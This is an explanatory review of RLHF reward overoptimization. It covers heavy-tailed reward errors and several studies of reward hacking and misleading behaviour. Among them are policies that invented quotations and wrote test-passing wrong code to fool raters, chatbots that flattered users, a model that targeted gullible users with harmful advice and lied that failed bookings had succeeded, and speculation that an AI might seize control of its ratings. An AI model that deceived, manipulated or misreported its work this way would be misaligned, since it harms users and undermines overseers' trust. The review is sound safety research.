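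The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalty would let both the reward and the distance grow, and then U might still rise. They are more worried about training that holds the distance to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the average reward is large, training at a fixed distance may raise the reward more by making the policy's rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

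When the errors are independent and light-tailed, the penalty works as intended. If U has no upper limit, the best policy's expected U rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

### What tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and they also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

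Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem's exploit gains much more reward for much less divergence, though a stronger search might find better sequences.

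Later findings on other open models are mostly consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined nine sets of scores from a Skywork reward model on competition mathematics. The full distributions were lopsided, with several peaks, but the top 20% of each closely fitted a normal tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to add heavy tails artificially for its experiments.

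These tests measured scores, but the theorems are about errors. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, because U would have to cancel the extreme errors to keep the scores light-tailed. They don't show whether the errors are independent of quality, though, and the evidence on independence is less reassuring.

Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public data with 32 answers to each prompt, marked against answer keys or by automatic checks. In six combinations, all on a programming task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two draws and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With Starling-7B, apparently the same model that Kwa and colleagues had tested, correctness fell from the first extra draw, by 16.5 points in total.

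The spread of the top scores did not predict well where limiting n would help. The correctness of high-scoring answers predicted it very well, but so did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, so Gui and colleagues don't claim that looking at the tail replaces standard tests. Such failures were also rare, at least up to 32 draws.

### When errors depend on quality

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that when errors are independent of U, even extreme selection does no worse on average than choosing at random. The proof is that among outputs with the same error, only those with high enough U pass the threshold, so selection can raise their average U but never lower it.

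After a small change to the normal case, selecting for higher R no longer guarantees unlimited improvement in U. Suppose U and the error are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Expected U then rises by 0.2 for each one-point increase in R. Now suppose instead that the error is zero whenever U is below −1 or above 1. R is more accurate than before and still correct on average at every level of U, but selection works much worse. Among outputs with R above 5, those with U between −1 and 1 outnumber those with U above 5 by almost 19,000 to 1, because an output outside the middle range now needs a U above 5 to score that high.

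Kwa and colleagues, who use this counterexample, give the limit of expected U as 0, but it is 1, because better outputs within the middle band still need less error to be selected. Their conclusion holds anyway, since U stays bounded however hard the developer selects. The success with independent errors depended on excellent outputs being overrated as often as mediocre ones.

If the errors vary most among bad outputs, selection can do worse than chance. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on quality, extreme selection leads to the level of quality with the largest spread. *On Goodhart's law* gives a heavy-tailed example in which expected U falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, with only the thickness of its tail changing. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which a lighter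 tail makes the goal fall faster, because large errors occur mainly where the goal is low.

Real reward models seem to have this kind of dependence. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones. If both sets of scores are normal, the top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

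n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Correct answers win at first because their average score is higher, but wrong answers win after enough draws because their scores are more spread out. If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, wrong answers start to win at about 3,000 draws. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4, this happens at about 23 draws.

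Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Ratings of unfamiliar outputs

Suppose a policy learns to write arguments so persuasive that raters give a 10 to whatever it recommends. The equation R = U + rating error + learning error still holds, but the rating error on those outputs is 10 − U. The error grows as the outputs get worse, and the rating carries no information about quality. In a comment on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about human feedback, one reader objects on similar grounds to treating a score as true value plus error, because this suggests that every score contains some true value, when optimization may remove it entirely.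 A defender of the additive model replies that tricks that fool a rater do add to the score, but concedes that independence is a very strong assumption.

Tests on ordinary outputs might miss the problem. If one output in a million is this persuasive, a best-of-1,000 test has a 0.1% chance of including one, while sampling a million outputs has a 63% chance.

An output can also change what people want, and *On Goodhart's law* includes a small simulation of this. A recommendation algorithm learns from a user whose preferences drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimated this drift. Its correlation with the true goal was 0.8, but the version it ranked first scored 986 on that goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The example is artificial, but it shows that a measure can look good on average and still select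 a version that does far worse than the best one.

People disagree about how much of this danger comes from raters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best model of their answers will also predict those errors and give high scores to outputs that cause them. On this view, eliminating the learning gap doesn't help, and a system that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

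In the dialogue, Eli Tyre asks why an estimate that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be so dangerous. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replies that the word "bias" misleadingly suggests the ratings are nearly right. He thinks they are wildly wrong in some situations, and that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization rather than approximation, because an approximation that is close everywhere is safe.

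If R is always within C points of U, the output with the highest R is at most 2C points worse than the best one available. With errors of at most half a point, the developer loses at most one point, however strong the optimization. This bound requires R to be close to U everywhere, and the example Tyre raises as an objection doesn't meet that condition. He once tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day and ended up reading easier books, which seems to be an ordinary failure of approximation, but page count was far off as a measure of the value of easy books. Large errors can occur in familiar situations as well as strange ones.

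Tyre's main reply is that enough varied examples might specify what matters. Someone could show an AI a trillion situations they consider happy, including many edge cases. The AI wouldn't learn exactly that person's concept, but the remaining differences might be harmless. For example, Tyre would not mind if the happy people turned out to be computer emulations, but he would be horrified if they had no conscious experience. He hopes the examples would rule that out.

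Wentworth expects an AI to learn a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. But he worries that training will favour pursuing ratings, because a system that does so gets more reward wherever ratings and happiness differ. After deployment, such a system might seize control of the rating process. Tyre answers that developers would penalize such behaviour in simulations, but Wentworth thinks a capable system could learn that only the real raters' scores count. Tyre is unconvinced at first, partly because simpler aversions learned early, such as an aversion to harming people, might persist. By the end he tentatively accepts Wentworth's argument, though he puts limited weight on any prediction about what superintelligent systems will be like.

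Varied examples work well against the learning gap because the reward model has to extrapolate less. They help with the rating gap only if the labels are right in the cases that matter. So Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when raters can't recognize the failure, and Tyre's is strongest when they can but the data happen not to include it.

### Bounded rating scales

A rating on a scale of 1 to 10 can't be more than 9 points too high, so its error can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. A bounded reward also rules out the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which require unbounded rewards. But a reward model trained on comparisons has no such ceiling, even though each comparison is only a choice between two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins 99% of the time has a reward 4.6 points higher than the other answer's, and one that wins 99.99% of the time has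 a reward 9.2 points higher.

Developers can cap the reward, though this may discard real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would not reflect how far huge gains or losses went beyond the cap.

A ceiling also creates ties. Suppose 2% of outputs receive the top rating of 10. Three quarters of these have an idealized approval, U, of 10, and the rest have a U of 2. Once n is large enough to find a 10 every time, the chosen output's average U is 8 with random tie-breaking, and further draws don't change it. If the learned estimate breaks the ties, however, a slight error in favor of the misleading outputs could bring U down to 2, although every chosen output would still be rated 10. The gaps interact here because raters give both kinds of output the same rating, so the reward model's small errors determine which kind is chosen.

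"Heavy tail" can also mean something different on a bounded scale. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses it for scores that cluster near the maximum, which is closer to the problem of ties than to the problem of rare, enormous errors.

Bounding U doesn't prevent failure either. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world whose value is happiness x plus beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and no beauty. If both started at 3, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Rescaling total value to run from 0 to 1 would change the numbers but not which states are better, so the same failure would occur. A lower limit on each quality can still reduce the harm. If both started at 2, total value rises slightly, because there was little beauty to lose.

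### Accuracy among the best outputs

Strong optimization draws most of its outputs from the top of the reward model's ranking, so mistakes there matter far more than mistakes elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues quantified this in *Chasing the Tail* (2025). They describe each answer by its true rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and treat the reward model as a rearrangement of those ranks. Optimization at strength s multiplies the probability of an answer with learned rank u by a factor proportional to e^(su). The KL distance depends only on s, so different rearrangements can be compared at equal distance.

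At s = 50, the distance is 2.9 nats, and their formula gives these average true ranks:

| What the reward model gets wrong | Average true rank after optimization |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 |
| It reverses the order of the bottom 90% | 0.97 |
| It reverses the order of the top half | 0.52 |

Under extreme optimization, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly is almost as useful as a perfect one, while a model that is right about the bottom half but wrong about the top half barely improves on the starting average of 0.5. With weaker optimization, the first model's errors do more harm and the second's do less, so a test that uses weak optimization could favour the model that does worse under extreme optimization.

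Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy among the best answers. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics, then revise them by finding what distinguished one very good answer from another. Before revision, the rubrics' scores matched GPT-4.1's preference in 66% of pairs of answers from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as mistakes, and good answers often tie because they meet the same criteria. Revision with four pairs of very good answers raised accuracy from 40% to 49% on the stronger model's answers and from 66% to 69% on the weaker model's.

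Policies trained with the better rubrics improved for longer before declining. On medical questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to a comparison model's 22% of the time with the original rubrics and 34% of the time with the best revised ones. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, the result mainly concerns the learning gap. Scores on a separate medical benchmark with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35, so at least some of the improvement went beyond GPT-4.1's preferences.

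## An experiment that measured correctness, human approval and learned reward

Most of the experiments described so far compared only two of the three quantities, or compared one model's scores with another's. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) measured correctness and human approval before and after training models to score well on imitations of human ratings. They concluded that RLHF had made the models more convincing but no better at their tasks. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026) reported faults in the study's training code that weaken this conclusion.

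### The tasks and the training rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each question. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests, which run the program on set inputs and check what it returns. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

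Both policies had 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on example arguments and DeepSeek-Coder on example programs, then optimized them with proximal policy optimization. They used three rewards, each in a separate run:

- The general reward for reading questions came from a model trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
- The task-specific reward came from a model trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments like the ones the policy had to write.
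- The programming reward was a rule. In a pilot study, participants mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest official tests.

The programming reward therefore copied the raters' shortcut by design. A learned reward model would have had to pick up the shortcut from their ratings, but the researchers had too few ratings of programs to train one.

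### The human ratings

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance platform Upwork. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming but dropped those who did badly in a training phase, including some who simply agreed with the model.

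Raters had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the full passage on screen, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0 to 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Raters did not know whether an output came from the starting policy or the trained one, and none saw the same question twice.

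The researchers chose 250 questions for each comparison, including 200 on which the two policies were both right or both wrong and 50 on which only one was right. They then reweighted the results to reflect how often each case occurred.

### More approval, no more correctness

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
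|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so the increase in that column doesn't depend on which questions each policy could answer.

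With the general reward, Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points while human approval rose by 9.4. If correctness stands in for idealized approval, the average rating gap widened by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points. This gap is the share of outputs that raters wrongly approved minus the share they wrongly rejected, and the error rate is the sum of the two shares. Since the error rate rose by 7.4 points, wrong rejections must have fallen by 1.9 points and wrong approvals must have risen by 9.3, which accounts for almost all of the increase in approval.

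With the task-specific reward, by contrast, the same arithmetic gives a rise of about 11 points in wrong approvals and about 5 points in wrong rejections if correctness stayed exactly level. Raters became worse at recognizing both right and wrong answers, and their final error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't explain these results. The programming figure is the least secure because it represents nine of only ten raters. Raters also stayed careful. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes on answers from both policies. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

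### How wrong outputs became convincing

Both reading policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more believable. When asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, both policies wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting policy gave a loose chain of reasoning, while the trained policy added supposed quotations with figures for the economic benefits to several countries. The rater agreed with the trained policy's answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

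The trained policy also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it argued for the same answer throughout. The starting policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed easily. Raters also often spotted the starting policy's errors about cause and effect, but the trained policy's errors were subtler.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test the rater wrote. One program passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed none of the official tests, but it failed the rater's first test, so it did not mislead the rater. The trained policy also wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on tests. The trained policy made fewer of the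 obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

None of this requires the policy to represent its output as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from the policy's internal activations, using a method that worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On their own policy, the method did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the policy did not represent these programs as faulty, since its reward never depended on the harder tests they failed.

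### Training on true correctness

The researchers also trained policies directly on correctness, rewarding a reading answer only if it chose the right option and a program only if it passed every test. They then collected human ratings on 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than in the main experiment.

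This comparison supports the view that the flawed rewards, and not reinforcement learning in general, produced the convincing errors. The evidence is less clear for the reading task, because a reward for choosing the right option does not train the policy to write a good argument. Raters often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". A reward that accurately judged both the answer and the argument might have made the policy more correct and more persuasive.

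### What the correlations can settle

Wen and colleagues report that human ratings of programs correlated more strongly with the training reward (0.59), which was based on whether a program passed two simple tests, than with correctness (0.49).

Different raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, which the researchers describe as only slightly higher than the reward's correlation of 0.59 with human ratings. That comparison makes the reward look closer to the raters than it was, because both ratings in a pair contain random error and the reward contains none. If raters' random errors are independent, a perfect predictor of their shared judgement would correlate with a single rating at √0.63, or about 0.79.

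The correlation between reward and correctness would be 0.59 × 0.49 = 0.29 if the reward contained no information about correctness beyond the rating. But given only these two correlations, the bounds on chained correlations allow any value from −0.41 to 0.99.

The way the researchers built the reward narrows the range. A correct program passes every test, including the two that earn the reward, so the correlation can't be negative. If u is the share of programs that are correct and v is the share that earn the reward, the correlation is

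√[u(1 − v) / (v(1 − u))].

Chandna and colleagues measured the starting policy's accuracy at 35%. Suppose half of its programs earned the reward (an invented figure). The correlation between correctness and reward would be 0.73, far above the product. The product rule fails here because raters sometimes reject correct programs, even though every correct program earns the reward.

Optimization lowers this correlation by raising v without raising u. If 87% of programs earned the reward and 35% were still correct, the correlation would fall from 0.73 to 0.28. The two tests would be unchanged, but passing them would no longer be much evidence of correctness, because nearly every program would pass.

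### Stories that the models could not read

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the experiment and first reran its code for the reading task with the general reward. They reproduced the main pattern in training, in which the learned reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But each trained policy had one letter, A or B, that it gave about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had released already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

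They found a likely cause in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged that about 86 to 88% did not. This is one model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full story, so it probably understood most of them.

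During the policy's training, the reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. They couldn't distinguish invented quotations from real ones, and could score an answer only by how plausible it sounded. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have reliably identified it anyway, the policy could earn more reward mainly by making better arguments.

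Wen and colleagues did not discuss these restrictions in their paper. An appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model and the policy, and does not mention the story for either. The policy did receive part of the story, so a reader could not have inferred the real setup from the table.

Correctness rose in the run trained on true correctness, which complicates the critique a little. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right when the reward depended on correctness. The reward model's lack of information would then have mattered as well as the policy's. Wen and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that their training code worked, which shows how they could have missed the problem.

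The code for the programming task had similar but milder limits. It cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and allowed programs of at most 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit might have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. They doubt that these limits explain most of the programming result, but they did not test this.

### Training with the full story

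To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story. They had to use a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because Llama 2 can't take in more than 4,096 tokens. They also asked the policy to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a checker that would mark each quotation as verified or unverified.

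Correctness now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the new model and instructions but restored the shortened stories and again hid the story from the reward model. Correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. This result doesn't fit Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to test them separately. The checker is one possible cause, because marking invented quotations would remove one of the policy's most effective ways to mislead.

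Their test for reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) was also strict because it required correctness to fall, and the correctness of a policy that is already guessing cannot fall much. If the reward rose while correctness stayed at chance, they would not have counted it as hacking, although Wen and colleagues would have counted a similar pattern in human approval as evidence of misleading behaviour.

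Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they did not retrain policies with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. They argue that a policy which doesn't exploit the reward model is unlikely to mislead people either. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. Suppose raters approved 47% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70% afterwards, as in the original experiment. Wrong answers would then be more convincing, but because their share fell from 51% to 28%, the share of all answers that raters wrongly approved would still fall from 24% to 20%.

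### The dispute over realism and intent

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They argued that the deception was still unintended because they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that an exploitable reward does not make the result intentional, since many ordinary rewards can also be exploited.

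They also defended the setup as realistic, since common training software shortens long inputs and many companies can't afford to train on full documents, even if the leading laboratories can. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They pointed to earlier studies of debate in which human judges also hadn't seen the whole story.

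The reply is more convincing about intent than about realism. Nobody has shown that the researchers wanted the policy to mislead people, and they acknowledge that intent is a matter of degree. But their paper presented the behaviour as a natural result of standard, innocuous practice, and a model organism with deliberately weakened graders doesn't establish that. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier studies had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward models had no such help and couldn't do even the spot checks a hurried person can.

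The comparison with hurried people is partly fair. Finishing a 5,000-token story in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. Raters could search for a quotation or skim a few paragraphs, but they couldn't read the story and judge the argument in that time.

### From the learned estimate to the human rating

The faults in the code affected how the policies learned, but not how people judged the results. Raters who could see the full passage did approve more of the trained policies' wrong answers. So the human study is still good evidence that errors that exploit R can carry over to H, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces them.

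In the reading task, the problem began partly as a gap between human ratings and learned reward. The reward model, unlike a rater, could not look for a quotation in the story, so invented evidence could earn more reward than a careful rater would have given it. Optimization favoured that kind of evidence. Most raters then failed to catch it in three minutes, so approval rose too, and the error became part of the gap between idealized approval and human ratings. New ratings gathered under the same conditions would also have shown an apparent improvement. By contrast, the labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project could see at once that the overoptimized summaries were bad. An error in the learned reward carries over into human ratings if raters cannot detect it with the time and information they have.

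In the programming task, the reward and the raters' judgments had the same error from the start, because both relied on a few simple tests. The policy never had access to the raters' tests, but programs that passed the reward's two tests tended to pass the raters' tests too. The size of the effect may depend on how closely the reward rule matched these raters' habits. A rater who tried large or unusual inputs would have caught more of the wrong programs.

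Withholding information from both the policy and its grader can produce convincing errors, because it removes most of the reward for being right but not the reward for sounding right. A gap between reward and correctness can also open without such withholding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini policy on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole question and written solution, but not the policy's private reasoning. Accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and true correctness fell steadily.

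That result also limits what the corrected reading run can show, because the policy might have begun to exploit the reward model later in training. Chandna and colleagues stopped after 536 steps, when correctness and reward were both higher than at the start. But Kenton and colleagues used no human raters, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have accepted the wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

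## Further evidence that feedback training rewards being convincing

Wen and colleagues paid their raters more for correct judgements, and their policy had no information about the person who would judge its output. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions has neither safeguard. Nobody pays users to check a reply before they press the thumbs-up button, and the chatbot can use whatever they have written about themselves.

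### Paid annotators and users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that if a model can't tell annotators apart, a trick has to work on the average annotator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouraging a bad habit raises the rating by 5 points for 2% of people and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.88 points, but a model that could recognize the 2% from their messages and encouraged only them would raise it by 0.1 points. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model are closer to users, because they also reveal something about themselves.

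User feedback also has advantages, because users know what they wanted from a reply and some later find out whether it worked, though often after they have rated it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Switching from annotators to users could therefore narrow the rating gap on some outputs and widen it on others.

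### Two chatbots trained on users' reactions

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

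A new reward doesn't need much weight to have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-based reward scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. In a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs-based reward has more than a quarter of the weight.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

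Since both the training reward and the trial users favoured the update, the failure seems to have been mainly in the rating gap. The testers' unease was a rough sign of what people might think on reflection. But OpenAI published no figures showing how far approval and quality diverged, and it had changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of the thumbs data. User feedback was also among the signals it was monitoring when it decided, two days after the release, that something was wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that the timing of the ratings mattered as well as who gave them.

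Meta's experiment provides the numbers that OpenAI's account lacks. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply. Users did so for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Across 10 versions of the chatbot that were not directly optimized for hearts, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. The researchers then trained new versions on this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' judgements.

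In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward, but its scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models fell. Its tone became more effusive, and too much optimization produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation warmly, so the policy had apparently learned to imitate those goodbyes.

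The learned estimate correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, so the learning gap can't explain the loss of helpfulness and safety. It is less clear that the rating gap widened, because the helpfulness and safety scores were learned estimates of annotators' preferences. Hearts also carried some information about quality, since they generally correlated positively with helpfulness, and users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week.

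### Finding the most susceptible users

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study outcomes too harmful to test on real ones. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In one setting, Llama gave advice to users tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another, it tried to book a ticket, received an error message that the user couldn't see, and had to report back. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained Llama directly on this positive and negative feedback, without a separate reward model.

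When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to give them within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made most of the advice-seekers reward good advice, leaving only 2% who rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to encourage that 2% and still gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified the 2% from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy also targeted users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

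A failure that affects so few users can easily go unnoticed in average ratings. It also didn't show up in standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding general safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on those standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings. But the policy then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The simulated users still gave good feedback, and the filter often failed to recognize the manipulation.

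The researchers built the rating gap into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit such a gap, but doesn't show how large the gap is among real people. They argue that a small minority of real users would be enough for training to exploit, so it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic. That argument still requires some real users to reward harmful replies and to be recognizable from what they write.

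### Claims made without regard to truth

The booking assistant lied because users couldn't see the error message. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar imbalance in a simulated shop, where an assistant could see a product's features but the shopper could see only its price. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech made without caring whether it is true, and the study tested whether RLHF made the assistant care less about the truth.

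They varied what the assistant's information showed about the feature that the shopper wanted, using 1,200 scenarios of each kind. With a version of Llama 3, they found:

| Assistant's information | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

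Before training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, the information supported only 39% of them, so a shopper would have had much less reason to believe such a claim.

Liang and colleagues also compared these claims with the probability that the model gave to each statement when they asked about it in a multiple-choice question. Their index of indifference is

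1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model claims the statement is true. A model that reliably says what it considers likely scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the index ignores the sign of r. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers attribute the change mainly to what the model said, because its multiple-choice answers still distinguished true from false statements. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign that their policy represented its faulty programs as faulty.

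These models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used feedback from Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, instead of from people. Llama played the shopper and judged the service. The project also tested a trained model with human participants, who looked for a product with a required feature, asked the model about it, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and all participants rated the service again.

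The first model's average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. A second model, which had learned from a simulated shopper who gave feedback only after seeing the outcome of the purchase, averaged 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards. On a scale where −1 means buying a product without the required feature and 1 means buying one with the feature at the lowest price, participants averaged −0.16 with the first model and 0.43 with the second.

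If the second rating stands in for idealized approval, the first model's rating gap was about 1.1 points and the second model's was close to zero. Immediate ratings would have slightly favored the worse assistant. Neither the simulated shopper nor the real participants had the product information, so false claims that pleased the simulated shopper also pleased the participants. This is further evidence that an error in the learned estimate can carry over into human ratings. But Liang and colleagues did not report how participants rated the model before training, so we can't tell from the study how much the training widened the gap.

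The second model also learned from feedback, so it is evidence against blaming feedback training in general. On a separate hallucination benchmark, where higher scores are better, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model and 0.43 for the first model, which was trained on immediate feedback. Feedback given after the outcome improved accuracy even on tasks unrelated to shopping. The first model made false claims about products, but its benchmark score barely changed.

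### Training a model to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models for persuasion, which a rating might reward by accident. In three experiments, later published in *Science*, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model meant to change their minds. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the models, mostly using a language model whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

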